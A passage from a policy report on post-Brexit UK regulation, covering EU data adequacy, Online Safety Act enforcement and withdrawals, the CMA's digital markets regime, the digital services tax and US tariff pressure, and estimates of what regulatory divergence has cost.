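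The EDPB's reservations were mostly about what Britain might do next. The Act lets ministers change the rules on automated decisions and transfers abroad through regulations, which Parliament scrutinises less closely than bills. For example, ministers can specify when a human has been meaningfully involved in a decision. They can also approve transfers to another country if protection there is "not materially lower" than in Britain, and the new test no longer mentions that country's surveillance laws or an independent regulator. The EDPB worried that European data could pass through Britain to somewhere less safe.

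Other concerns went beyond the Act. The board wanted the Commission to watch how the restructured regulator handled complaints and whether its penalties worked. It also criticised the Commission's draft for leaving out a reported secret order requiring Apple to be able to decrypt users' cloud storage. Open Rights Group (2025) objected to 2023 regulations that removed references to a right to data protection from British law. The Commission renewed the decision anyway, so Britain can diverge somewhat without losing access, but the board's concerns show where further changes would attract attention.

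### What losing adequacy would cost

The New Economics Foundation's *The cost of data inadequacy* (2020), written with University College London (UCL), gave an early estimate that UK firms would pay £1bn to £1.6bn in compliance costs without an EU data deal. Researchers interviewed more than sixty lawyers, data protection officers, business representatives and academics, calculated an average compliance cost for each size of firm, and combined these averages with the number of firms affected. The average ranged from £3,000 for a micro business to almost £163,000 for a large company, according to UCL Europe Blog's *UK firms face hefty compliance costs without EU data deal, report warns* (2020). UCL alone would have had to amend more than 5,000 contracts. The estimate covers paperwork but not lost sales.

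In DSIT's model, a firm pays for the clauses if they cost less than five years of profit on its EU sales, and otherwise stops selling to the EU. At the profit margin DSIT uses, about 9.4%, a micro business facing the £3,000 bill would stop selling there if its EU sales were less than about £6,400 a year.

On this basis, DSIT estimates that losing EU adequacy would lead to £410m in one-off compliance costs and £240m a year in lost exports, or about £2bn over ten years. The one-off costs alone would cancel out thirteen years of the Act's compliance savings. DSIT considers the loss of adequacy highly unlikely and leaves it out of the Act's headline value.

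The figures are uncertain. DSIT gave its lowest confidence rating to four of its six main assumptions, including the price of the clauses. Of the £240m in lost exports, £200m relates to goods and comes from an older analysis that officials could not update because they no longer had the customs data. Only £40m relates to services, where data matters most.

A second DSIT model, which covers only services and uses an international index of trade restrictions, gives much larger losses. It also includes the main benefit of a separate regime, the freedom to open data flows with other countries. Britain has already opened flows with South Korea and the United States, although the American arrangement extends the EU's own. The model adds flows with Australia, Brazil, India and Indonesia.

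| Scenario | Change in British services exports |
|---|---|
| Britain eases transfers to the four countries | +£477m |
| The four countries do the same for Britain | +£746m |
| They do the same, but the EU withdraws adequacy | −£1,561m |
| They do nothing, and the EU withdraws adequacy | −£2,804m |

The last figure is seventy times the £40m from the other model, so neither number deserves much weight. DSIT warns that the index is too crude to capture how adequacy works and may exaggerate the effects. The order of the scenarios is still informative, because even if all four countries cooperated fully, the gains would not make up for losing the EU. Neither model includes the effect on policing or public services.

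### Is the EU moving towards Britain?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the GDPR as part of a package that would also simplify the EU's AI Act. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that had no realistic way to identify the person. Organisations could more easily refuse abusive access requests, and websites could use some cookies without consent. The rules on automated decisions would also become more permissive.

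Several of these ideas resemble British ones. The 2025 Act had already relaxed the rules on cookies, automated decisions and searches for access requests, and the narrower definition of personal data is similar to a clause that Britain had dropped. There is little reason to think the Commission was following Britain, since it justified the package as a way to make European firms more competitive. Member states and the European Parliament can still amend or reject the proposals.

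If the EU loosens its rules, Britain will have more room to change its own, because the Commission compares British protection with the EU's. Britain could also end up with the stricter rule in places. A company might then have to treat a dataset as personal in Britain but not in the EU, and ministers would have to decide whether to revive a similar change they gave up to protect adequacy.

### A middle course or a veto?

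The arrangement has worked so far. Firms on both sides avoid standard contractual clauses, and Britain has rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The arrangement is a much looser commitment than dynamic alignment because Parliament does not have to adopt each new EU data law. Ending it would also hurt EU firms, which would share the paperwork and, in DSIT's trade model, sell less to Britain.

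The EU still has more power in this agreement. The Commission cannot block a British bill, but it can make the law very costly for Britain after it passes, and no one knows exactly how much divergence would lead it to do so. Cautious ministers will therefore stay well inside the limit, probably forgoing some reforms that the EU would have accepted. The uncertainty also gives the EU influence over British surveillance powers that have little to do with trade.

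Adequacy is a workable middle course for a country that wants modest changes, but it comes close to a veto on replacing the GDPR with something fundamentally different, because the likely savings are small compared with the cost of losing EU data. How much it constrains Britain depends largely on how ministers use their new powers before the Commission's review, due around the end of 2029.

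## Online services: which firms complied, which withdrew

In data protection, Britain could move only as far as the EU would tolerate. For online safety, it wrote its own law, the Online Safety Act 2023, and applied it to companies that are mostly American. Britain did not inherit the EU's own law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), because it was passed after Britain left. The Online Safety Act therefore tests whether a mid-sized country can make foreign technology firms change their products.

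### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where people can see what other users post, such as social networks, forums and file-sharing sites. A company with no office in Britain is still covered if its service has a significant number of British users, targets them, or poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and has estimated that it applies to more than 100,000 services.

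SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025) describes how the duties took effect in stages. Since March 2025, providers have had to assess the risk that people in Britain will come across illegal content, take steps to reduce that risk, and remove the content when they learn of it. Duties to protect children followed in July. Services that allow pornography, or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must use "highly effective" age checks, such as a face scan or a photo of an identity document, and not just ask users to tick a box saying they are over 18.

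Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a firm that follows them counts as compliant. Ofcom can fine a firm up to £18m or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to cut a service off.

| | Online Safety Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Covered, with fewer measures if risks are low | Exempt from many of the duties on platforms |
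| Heaviest duties | Depend on risk as well as size | Fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Age checks | Compulsory for pornography and some other content | General duty to protect minors; guidelines recommend checks for pornography |
| Enforcer | Ofcom | European Commission for the largest services, national authorities for the rest |
| Maximum fine | £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue | 6% of worldwide turnover |

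The DSA mainly regulates procedure. Platforms must let people report illegal posts, explain removals and hear appeals, and the largest must also give researchers access to data. The British codes go further into how a service works, for example by asking some services to scan uploads for known child abuse images. The first row of the table matters most for withdrawals, because a volunteer-run hobby forum must write a risk assessment in Britain but has much less to do under the DSA.

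### What the large platforms did in 2025

Most firms complied. When the child protection duties began on 25 July 2025, Reddit, X, Discord, Bluesky, the dating app Grindr and the biggest pornography sites introduced age checks for British users. Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms* reports that most major pornography services now either check ages or restrict access from Britain.

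Firms that complied generally did so for Britain alone. The law firm RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act does not require a platform to restrict what people in other countries see, so a global service whose normal controls fall short needs extra ones only for British users. Geo-blocking kept compliance costs low, but users could easily avoid the rules with virtual private networks, which hide their location. Use of these networks jumped in the weeks after the checks began.

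Bluesky, a social network with a few dozen staff, accepted the British rules in July 2025 but blocked everyone in Mississippi a month later. A new law in Mississippi, a state of three million people, required it to check the age of every user and get parental consent for children. In Britain, adults who skipped the check lost only adult content and direct messages. Mississippi was a smaller market with a more intrusive rule, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether market size or the rule mattered more.

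Initial compliance did not always last. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, introduced age checks in July 2025, then announced in January 2026 that in Britain it would admit only users who had already verified their age. It complained that visitors were moving to sites that ignored the law. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo had complied with its duty to keep children away from pornography.

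X has been the most difficult of the large platforms. Ofcom began investigating it in January 2026 after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. X then blocked some of these image requests in countries where the results were illegal. By October it had also submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom (2026). Britain has so far obtained some changes and regular reporting from X, while the EU, a larger market, fined it €120m under the DSA in December 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

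### The sites that left

The first services to withdraw were small. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, and the video site BitChute blocked British visitors in spring 2025. The Hamster Forum, a site for pet owners, closed that March and sent its members to Instagram. The founder of a London cycling forum announced that it would close, citing personal liability, but the forum stayed open. There is no reliable count of how many others closed or blocked British visitors.

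A hobby forum earns nothing from its British members, so the fixed burden of complying can be enough to make it withdraw, even if that burden is only a few days spent on a risk assessment or a small chance of a large fine. Ofcom argued that a small, low-risk site would have little to do, but a volunteer still had to read enough of the rules to find that out.

Some services left in response to enforcement. When Ofcom pressed file-sharing sites to scan for child abuse images, several began scanning and others blocked users in Britain. The image-hosting site Imgur cut off British users on 30 September 2025, after the data regulator told its owner, MediaLab, that it planned to fine the company under British data protection law over children's data. The regulator said that leaving would not erase past breaches and fined MediaLab in February 2026.

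When a site blocks British users, the result may be good if the site is dangerous and unwilling to change, but it is a loss if the site is harmless. A list of withdrawals does not separate these cases, and nobody has estimated what British users lost.

The message board 4chan kept serving British users without following the rules, and in August 2025 it sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that the Online Safety Act could not override American free speech rights. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October. Ofcom later issued a wider decision, covered by RPC, that dealt with age checks, risk assessment and transparency, and added daily penalties for delay.

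### Fines that few firms paid

One of Ofcom's first large fines under the Online Safety Act was £1m for AVS Group, which ran 18 adult websites without robust age checks. Ofcom fined the company another £50,000 for ignoring requests for information (NE Herald, *UK's Ofcom imposes first £1mn Online Safety Act fine*). Early in 2026 Ofcom fined Kick Online Entertainment £800,000, its fifth fine under the Act by Slaughter and May's count. In February it fined 8579 LLC £1.35m (Antoniou 2026, *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement with new fines over age-assurance failures*).

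By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines, worth more than £7m, to 11 providers. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, gave these figures in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*).

Most of the fined companies have no assets in Britain to seize. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that by the end of June, Ofcom had imposed £6.1m of the fines on nine companies that were based abroad or did not state their location. To collect, Ofcom may have to find the owners, serve papers on them and persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Griffiths adds that some providers deliberately incorporate in places that require little information.

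But a fine can change a service's behaviour even if it goes unpaid. In September 2026 an adult site introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined its provider £730,000. Ofcom's early cases were mostly against small services, so the low collection rate is weak evidence about the largest companies. Those companies typically have British assets, and Griffiths expects them to be more likely to pay.

A gap in the law also favours firms that leave. Ofcom can ask for a court order to block a site only while the site is breaking the rules. If the provider blocks British visitors, the breach ends, and an unpaid fine is not enough for Ofcom to seek an order. The provider can then reopen the site to Britain by changing its settings. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders in both situations, along with orders that extend automatically to copies of a blocked site.

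The duties keep growing. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger measures for sites and apps. Companies that have already built British controls can probably add to them at modest cost, but each addition makes it more expensive for newcomers to enter the market.

### Rules written for one firm at a time

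Britain regulates the market power of the largest firms with requirements written for each firm. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), by contrast, gives every "gatekeeper" platform the same list of obligations, which the first gatekeepers had to meet by March 2024. Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates a firm and may designate it as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity for five years. The CMA can impose requirements only after designating the firm and consulting on each requirement. It can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

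The regime began in January 2025. That October the CMA designated Google for search, then Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. Google's mobile designation runs until 22 October 2030, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years* (2026). In October 2026 the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) set out a case for adding Microsoft's business software.

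| Issue | Position in Britain by early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publishers opting out of Google's AI features | In place since June |
| Fair ranking in Google search | Imposed in June |
| Letting users move their search data to other services | Imposed in June |
| Choice of search provider on Android and Chrome | Proposed, then revised in September |
| Apple's app review, use of data and interoperability | Commitments from Apple, published in April |
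| Letting apps point users to cheaper payment options | Proposed in June |

Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search* describes the three requirements on Google, including an opt-out for publishers. Publishers had complained that Google used their articles to write AI answers, and that they could not refuse without risking their place in search results. The opt-out is the best argument for the British method, because it shows that a regulator that writes requirements for one firm can deal with a new problem without waiting for a general list to be amended. The European Commission had opened an investigation into the same practice only in December 2025.

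The CMA's method is slow where the EU already has a rule. The DMA has required gatekeepers to let apps tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere since 2024, and the Commission fined Apple €500m over this in April 2025. More than a year later, the CMA proposed a similar rule to loosen what it calls an "effective duopoly" (Young (2026), *Watchdog moves to crack Apple and Google's app store grip*), but it had not made a decision by November 2026. It had not decided on its search choice rule either. It published a revised version in September (CMA (2026)) and was still studying the responses on 5 November (Wraight (2026), *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

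Politics may also have slowed the regime. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, and told the agency to give more weight to growth. Apple made commitments instead of having requirements imposed on it (AiSeek's *UK Competition Regulator Designates Apple With Strategic Market Status* (2026)). Commitments suit a country that wants to avoid a fight, but their results depend more on the firm's goodwill. It is too early to judge whether the regime has lowered prices or helped rivals. No designated firm has withdrawn a major product from Britain because of it, though the firms have had little to react to yet.

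### Products withheld from Britain and from the EU

The best-known British withdrawal was that of Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of what a customer keeps in iCloud, including device backups and photos, so that even Apple cannot read it. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, to make such data accessible, and that the order covered users worldwide. On 21 February Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users would have to turn it off later.

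Apple went on selling iPhones and iCloud storage in Britain. It withdrew an optional setting there that gave iCloud data stronger protection, to avoid weakening that protection everywhere. British customers who wanted the setting had to go without it. The government also got part of what it wanted, because Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and can hand over their contents in response to a warrant. In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported a new order, limited to British users. The setting was still unavailable to new British users then.

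Firms can also win concessions by threatening to leave. In 2023 WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave Britain than scan encrypted messages, which a clause in the Online Safety Bill could have forced them to do. The clause became law, but ministers told Parliament that Ofcom would use it only if a technically feasible method existed.

Companies have also held back products from the EU, although it has about 450 million people. In several of these cases, Britain received the product first.

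| Product | Available in Britain | Available in the EU | Rules in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's Threads social network | July 2023 | December 2023 | DMA limits on combining data |
| Meta AI assistant | October 2024 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | December 2024 | End of March 2025 | DMA interoperability |
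| Apple's iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | Still missing at the end of 2025 | DMA interoperability |

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, gives the best evidence that the rules mattered. Europeans could use it on Macs from October 2024, five months before they could on iPhones. The DMA covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Apple argued that opening such features to competitors could endanger users' privacy. The Commission's competition chief at the time, Margrethe Vestager, took the delay as a sign that Apple knew it was shutting out competition. Apple's account is weak evidence of how hard compliance would have been, because a firm that wants a rule changed has a reason to blame the rule for a delay.

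Most of the delayed products reached the EU within about five months. Firms usually launch in a big market eventually because its size justifies the engineering work. Britain diverged passively, by not adopting the EU's Digital Markets Act, and got some popular features a few months earlier as a result. But British app developers lacked rights that their European competitors already had.

### The digital services tax and American tariffs

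Foreign governments, like firms, can push back. Since 2020 Britain has charged a 2% digital services tax on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. It applies only to groups that earn more than £500m worldwide from these activities and more than £25m from British users, and the first £25m from British users is exempt. Ministers introduced it as a temporary measure until countries agreed on a new way to tax multinationals, but Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) notes that the agreement never came.

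No large firm left because of Britain's digital services tax. Michel, an American critic of such taxes, describes in *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus* how companies pass on the cost instead. Google adds a surcharge to advertisers' invoices, Apple adjusts what it pays app developers, and Meta started charging "location fees" in several European countries in July 2026. A Treasury review found "some evidence" of higher consumer prices, according to City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax*. Because the tax takes 2% of sales and exempts small firms, it cannot make a small market unprofitable in the way a fixed approval cost can.

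The digital services tax raised £944m in 2025–26, up 17% on the year before (Brussels Signal (2026)). Nearly all the firms that pay it are American, and the US government calls it discriminatory. In 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, confirmed that both the tax and the Online Safety Act had come up in talks on avoiding American tariffs (Scottish Financial News, *PM confirms digital services tax on table in US tariff talks*). American officials objected to the Act on free speech grounds.

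Britain kept its digital services tax in the May 2025 trade deal with the United States, which cut tariffs on British cars. Canada scrapped its own digital tax the next month to restart trade talks, but Britain still kept its tax (Bloomberg Government's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025)). The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) confirmed the policy that November.

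President Trump then threatened Britain with "a big tariff" in April 2026 and, in June, promised a 100% tariff on any European country that implemented such a tax (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-UK Trade Relations*, 2026). In August his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the threats were "not a bluff" and accused Britain of using American companies as "piggy banks" (Spectator Australia, 2026). American imports of British goods were worth $64.8bn in 2025, roughly fifty times what the tax brings in.

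Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has softened Britain's position on the digital services tax without giving up the tax. In August, his government signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before he took office, diplomats told American officials he would not target their technology firms. Campaigners responded in September by asking him to extend the tax to AI companies, in a letter published by Tax Justice UK, *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026).

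The pressure may also have stopped new measures. Burnham had promised higher property taxes on out-of-town warehouses, but his chancellor ruled them out. The head of the trade body UKHospitality says officials told him that the White House would disapprove of a tax that hit Amazon (Armstrong 2026, *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’*). He represents pubs and hotels that wanted the change, so this is one interested party's account.

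Britain's concessions to the United States were mostly outside technology regulation. It opened duty-free quotas for American beef and ethanol, and under a separate agreement of April 2026 it promised that the NHS would pay 25% more for new medicines in exchange for relief from drug tariffs. The Online Safety Act remains in force, and Ofcom continues to fine American companies. Britain's clearest retreat on a technology rule concerned Apple's encryption, where it reportedly narrowed its order after American objections.

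### What separated compliance from withdrawal

| Case | Revenue at stake | Cost of a local version | Rule touched the core of the product? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social networks, age checks | Large for most | Low | No | Complied in Britain only |
| Hobby forums, risk assessment | None | High for a volunteer | No | Some closed or blocked Britain |
| Pornhub, age checks | Substantial | Moderate | Partly, as visitors want anonymity | Complied, then shut out new users |
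| Apple, access to encrypted data | Little from this feature | Unacceptable to Apple | Yes | Withdrew the feature only |
| Apple Intelligence, EU rules | Large | High at first | Partly | Arrived five months late |
| Digital services tax | Large | Almost nil | No | Stayed and passed on the cost |

Revenue explains why the big platforms stayed, but not why Apple withdrew a feature from Britain, where it earns a great deal. Apple did so because the order would have defeated the feature's purpose, and because it could remove the feature and keep the rest of its British business. Firms seem to give up as little as they can to end the conflict. A small site has only one service to withdraw, so it leaves Britain altogether.

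The ratings in the table are judgments, and the table includes only cases that made the news. It misses firms that never launched in Britain or quietly dropped a planned feature. The cases are therefore more useful for explaining known withdrawals than for predicting how many a new rule would cause. This also makes it hard to assess ministers' fear that strict AI rules would leave Britain without access to the most capable models.

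Firms also differ in how exposed they are to enforcement. A company with offices and customers in Britain has something to lose if it ignores the rules, while 4chan has almost nothing to lose. To make its rules bind firms like 4chan, a state needs a way to cut off their income or their access to its users. Britain has that power in law, but a provider can avoid it by blocking British visitors while Ofcom is monitoring it.

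## What the departures cost in total

Registering chemicals a second time would have cost British industry a one-off £2bn or so. The official estimate is that leaving the EU will eventually cost the economy about 4% of output, or more than £100bn a year. Duplicated registrations and certificates cannot account for a difference that large, so most of the loss must come from something other than British rules differing from European ones.

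### Estimates for the whole economy

The 4% is a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes the government's economic forecasts. It expects the 2020 trade treaty to leave long-run productivity 4% lower than if Britain had stayed in the EU, and exports and imports each about 15% lower. The OBR's *Brexit analysis* explains that officials based these figures on outside studies of how leaving would affect trade and productivity, and judged the treaty to be close to the typical free trade agreement assumed in the productivity studies.

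The forecasts have held up fairly well. The OBR's *How are our Brexit forecasting assumptions performing*, from March 2023, found trade broadly in line with its forecasts, investment much weaker than it had expected before the referendum, and migration higher. The OBR had still not changed its figures by November 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Brexit* (2026).

The newest academic estimate is larger. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of GDP at 6% to 8% by 2025. One of its two methods compares Britain's GDP per head with that of 33 other countries that had grown at similar rates before the referendum. The result depends on how much weight each country gets, so the paper uses five sets of weights. Britain's shortfall is 6% when large, nearby economies count most, and as much as 10% on other weightings. One of the weightings behind the larger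 figures, a "synthetic control", blends the countries whose past growth best matches Britain's. The United States, which grew quickly after 2016, makes up 61% of that blend.

The other way was to compare firms. Bloom and colleagues surveyed about 7,000 British businesses and scored each on its ties to the EU before 2016: exports, imports, workers, directors, ownership and the share of sales that EU regulation covered. They checked whether the more exposed firms did worse after the vote, allowing for the pandemic. The estimated losses were somewhat smaller, partly because firms with no EU ties also lost customers, which narrowed the difference between the groups.

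In *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, the economist Julian Jessop accepts that Brexit has probably done some harm but thinks the 6% to 8% estimate is far too high. British GDP per head rose by only 4% over the period, so an 8% shortfall implies it would otherwise have risen by about 12%. That looks high compared with Germany's growth but low compared with America's. The lower end of the range is safer, though Britain's neighbours also lost trade because of Brexit, so comparisons with them would understate Britain's loss.

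The two estimates are closer than they first appear. Bloom and colleagues put the productivity loss at 3% to 4%, in line with the OBR, and most of the rest of their figure comes from lower employment. A revised version of their paper keeps the GDP range but narrows the range for lost investment from 12–18% to 12–13%.

Trade has suffered more than output. *The costs of separation* (Springford and Spisak, 2026) estimates that Brexit has cut Britain's exports to the EU by about 12% and imports from it by about 16%. It estimates the fall at 16% for goods exports to the EU and 7% for services exports. *Leaving EU Behind* (Hale, Hunsaker and Pittaway, 2026), from the Resolution Foundation think tank, calculates that Britain would have sold £74bn more goods abroad in 2024 if it had kept its 2019 share of world markets. In its comparison of 29 rich economies, Britain had the largest shortfall left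 unexplained after allowing for high energy prices and Chinese competition.

| Estimate | What it measures | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBR | Long-run productivity | 4% lower | A forecast that rests on studies from before the treaty |
| Bloom and colleagues | GDP by 2025 | 6–8% lower | Sensitive to the choice of comparison countries |
| Springford and Spisak | Trade with the EU | Exports 12% lower, imports 16% lower | Covers the same years as Covid and the energy shock |
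| Hale and colleagues | Goods exports to all countries in 2024 | £74bn short | Assumes Britain would have kept its 2019 market share |

### Why differing rules explain only part of the loss

A good deal of the damage came while British firms were still trading inside the single market under EU rules. The OBR estimates that two-fifths of its 4% loss, or 1.6 percentage points, had already happened by the time the treaty took effect in January 2021, because uncertainty had held back investment. The Resolution Foundation's *The Big Brexit* also puts the rise in living costs just after the referendum at £870 a year for the average household.

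Some of the uncertainty was about regulation. A manufacturer may have put off building a factory in 2018 because nobody could say which product rules would apply in 2022. But this cost comes from not knowing the rules, and a country that announced a different rulebook early and kept to it would avoid much of it.

Customs formalities are another large part of the cost, and they would exist even if British and EU law were identical. To get the treaty's zero tariff, an importer has to show that the goods count as British or European. The OBR forecasts customs receipts averaging £1.9bn a year more than it expected in 2020, and the largest reason is that so many importers of EU goods pay a tariff they could have avoided by showing this.

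Springford and Spisak conclude that most of the lost trade came from leaving the single market rather than the customs union. When Britain left the single market, it lost recognition of its approvals, even though its rules were still almost identical to the EU's. Hale and colleagues find that Britain no longer has a comparative advantage in road vehicles or dairy products, meaning that each now makes up a smaller share of British exports than of world exports. Yet British producers of both kept following EU standards. A state can therefore keep its rules matched to the larger market's and still bear most of the cost of being outside it, as Swiss device makers found.

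Hale and colleagues looked at 16 products in priority industries where world demand had grown but Britain's share had fallen. British exports of these products fell faster to countries outside the EU than to those inside it, which new barriers at the EU border don't easily explain. They think Brexit caused this indirectly, by breaking up supply chains and sending investment elsewhere, and they call it a "slow puncture". That is plausible for products with parts from many countries, but the same pattern could appear if some of the decline had another cause.

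### Estimates of the regulatory part

Frontier Economics has tried to separate the effect of regulation on trade from everything else, in work for Best for Britain, a group that campaigns for closer ties with the EU. It used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them. It scored trade agreements by how far they commit the two sides to recognise each other's food rules, product standards and services rules, then estimated how much a higher score raises trade. Its report, *Modelling EU UK integration scenarios and the effects of protectionism*, applies the result to several futures, from a food agreement alone to British and EU rules drifting steadily apart.

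The approach treats regulation as a separate variable, unlike the economy-wide estimates. But countries sign deep agreements with partners they already trust and trade with heavily, so the model's estimate of an agreement's effect may include trade that would have happened anyway. The approach also scores treaties by their provisions, and two treaties with similar wording can work very differently at a port.

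A narrower estimate covers only duplicate testing. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, calculated that British goods exports to the EU would have been £3.7bn to £6.5bn a year higher from 2021 to 2024 if the two sides had recognised each other's test bodies (IPPR's *UK exports to EU could have been £6.5 billion a year higher*). Cars, electronics and medicines would have gained most. IPPR's *Aligning for growth* proposes such an agreement now. Duplicate testing would account for 5% to 9% of the £74bn goods gap. The two figures cover different markets and use different methods, so the share is only a rough guide, but it suggests that duplicate testing is a real but minor cost.

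Britain avoided most of this cost on imports by accepting EU approvals. The government estimated that continuing to accept the CE mark under 21 sets of product rules, instead of requiring the British mark, would save businesses a net £640.5m.

These figures include the current cost of duplication but not the future cost of divergence. By one estimate, 45% of the long-run effect of Brexit will come from continuing divergence and from the closer integration that Britain has missed since leaving. The EU keeps adding common rules, and each one moves Britain a little further from the market even if Parliament does nothing. If that estimate is roughly right, this passive divergence will matter more in the 2030s than it has so far.

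Hale and colleagues argue that Britain will not regain its old role as a gateway to Europe by copying EU rules unilaterally. They see the food agreement as a model for negotiated alignment in chemicals, machinery and vehicles, but warn that the EU may ask for free movement and budget payments in return.

### Two ways of counting what alignment is worth

The government forecasts that the food and carbon agreements will add a little over 0.2% to GDP by 2040. It uses the trade-based approach, which starts from savings at the border and is one of two approaches that the House of Lords European Affairs Committee distinguished in its November 2026 report on dynamic alignment. Even if the forecast is right, the two treaties will recover only about a twentieth of the 4% loss estimated by the OBR. The gain still compares well with those from trade deals further afield. The government expects its agreement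 with Australia to add 0.1% over 15 years, and Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025) estimates the long-run gain from new trade deals at only 0.2%.

The regulatory-costs approach estimates what EU rules cost all the firms that must follow them, including those that never export. It also counts as a cost the reforms a country gives up by promising to stay aligned. Its main advocate is Shanker Singham, who chairs the Growth Commission and gave evidence to the committee. He made the £15bn estimate for food rules, which City AM's *Realignment with the EU is a £15bn betrayal* gives as 0.5% of GDP. For the whole reset with the EU, the Growth Commission estimates gains of 0.98% of GDP per head and losses of 3.07%, a net loss worth £73bn.

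The critics' estimate of the gains is more than twice the 0.4% they say the prime minister relies on, so both camps agree that easier trade helps. As with the £15bn, they disagree about the reforms Britain would have made. Converted to pounds on the same basis as the £73bn, the 3.07% is worth more than £100bn a year, while the 2025 data protection reform saves firms about £31m.

The regulatory-costs approach still counts the burden on firms that never export, which the trade models leave out. A full account would include both the arable farmer's costs and the cheese maker's savings. It would also include what the rules protect, since fewer poisoned waterbirds or safer implants barely show up in GDP under either approach.

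### What it took to replace EU regulators

British bodies also had to take over work that EU agencies had done for all member states. The public cost of this is hard to calculate. The OBR counts the money that Britain no longer sends to the EU as part of departments' ordinary spending plans, so its figures do not show how much was spent on replacing those agencies. The growth of the civil service after the referendum does not isolate the cost either, because that period includes the pandemic.

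A shortage of specialists seems to have limited British regulators more than a shortage of money. In 2022 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, looked at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the Food Standards Agency and the Competition and Markets Authority. It found that they were struggling to recruit people with the right skills and that losing access to EU data had made their work harder. HSE's record on chemicals fits this. If each had cost as much as HSE's lead restriction, matching the EU's other dozen restrictions would have cost perhaps £12m to £15m, less than 1% of what industry faced for dossiers, but a regulator with few toxicologists cannot run a dozen such cases at once.

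So firms paid for the repeated dossiers and certificates, which were the expensive part of a separate regime. The work that would have produced different decisions was cheap by comparison, and Britain did little of it.

Even with a return to EU rules, officials and MPs will have to keep up with a large volume of new EU law, as the House of Lords European Affairs Committee warned. Regulators' budgets are small compared with Brexit's effect on tax revenue. Springford and Spisak calculate that, if the OBR's 4% estimate is right, about £40bn of the roughly £100bn in tax rises between 2019 and 2024 went to make up for Brexit.

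### The five cases compared

| Case | Cost of duplication | What Britain gained | Time until retreat | Form of retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | £2.17bn forecast, mostly unspent; about £630m under the new model | Ban on lead ammunition; lighter rules for some industrial users | Five years | Postponement, then lighter registration and following EU decisions |
| Medical devices and product marks | Few firms paid for a second certificate; no total for devices | Its own fault-reporting duties; a possible route for new products | Under three years for most goods, nearly six for devices | Postponement, then unilateral recognition |
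| Food and carbon trading | Up to £200 per food consignment; £800m in EU carbon charges expected by 2030 | Gene-edited crops in England; a lower carbon price for firms selling at home | Nearly six years | Dynamic alignment by treaty |
| Data protection | Little while EU approval lasts | Looser rules on automated decisions; about £31m a year | About a year for the boldest plans | Plans dropped before they became law; none since |
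| Online services | Separate controls for British users; no total | Age checks; publishers' opt-out from Google's AI features | None after 21 months of enforcement | None, apart from a narrower encryption order |

The sectors are more mixed than the table shows. In chemicals, Britain cut back the duty to register but kept the ban on lead shot. In medical devices, it dropped the compulsory British certificate but kept the duty on manufacturers to report faults that occur in Britain. The same regulators ran both sets of rules, so the strength of the regulator does not explain the difference. Britain gave up rules that made a firm prove to a British body what it had already proved to an EU one. The rules that lasted give the state something no EU approval provides, and they govern what happens in Britain after a product arrives, such as the use of lead shot, the reporting of faulty implants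 and children's access to pornography sites.

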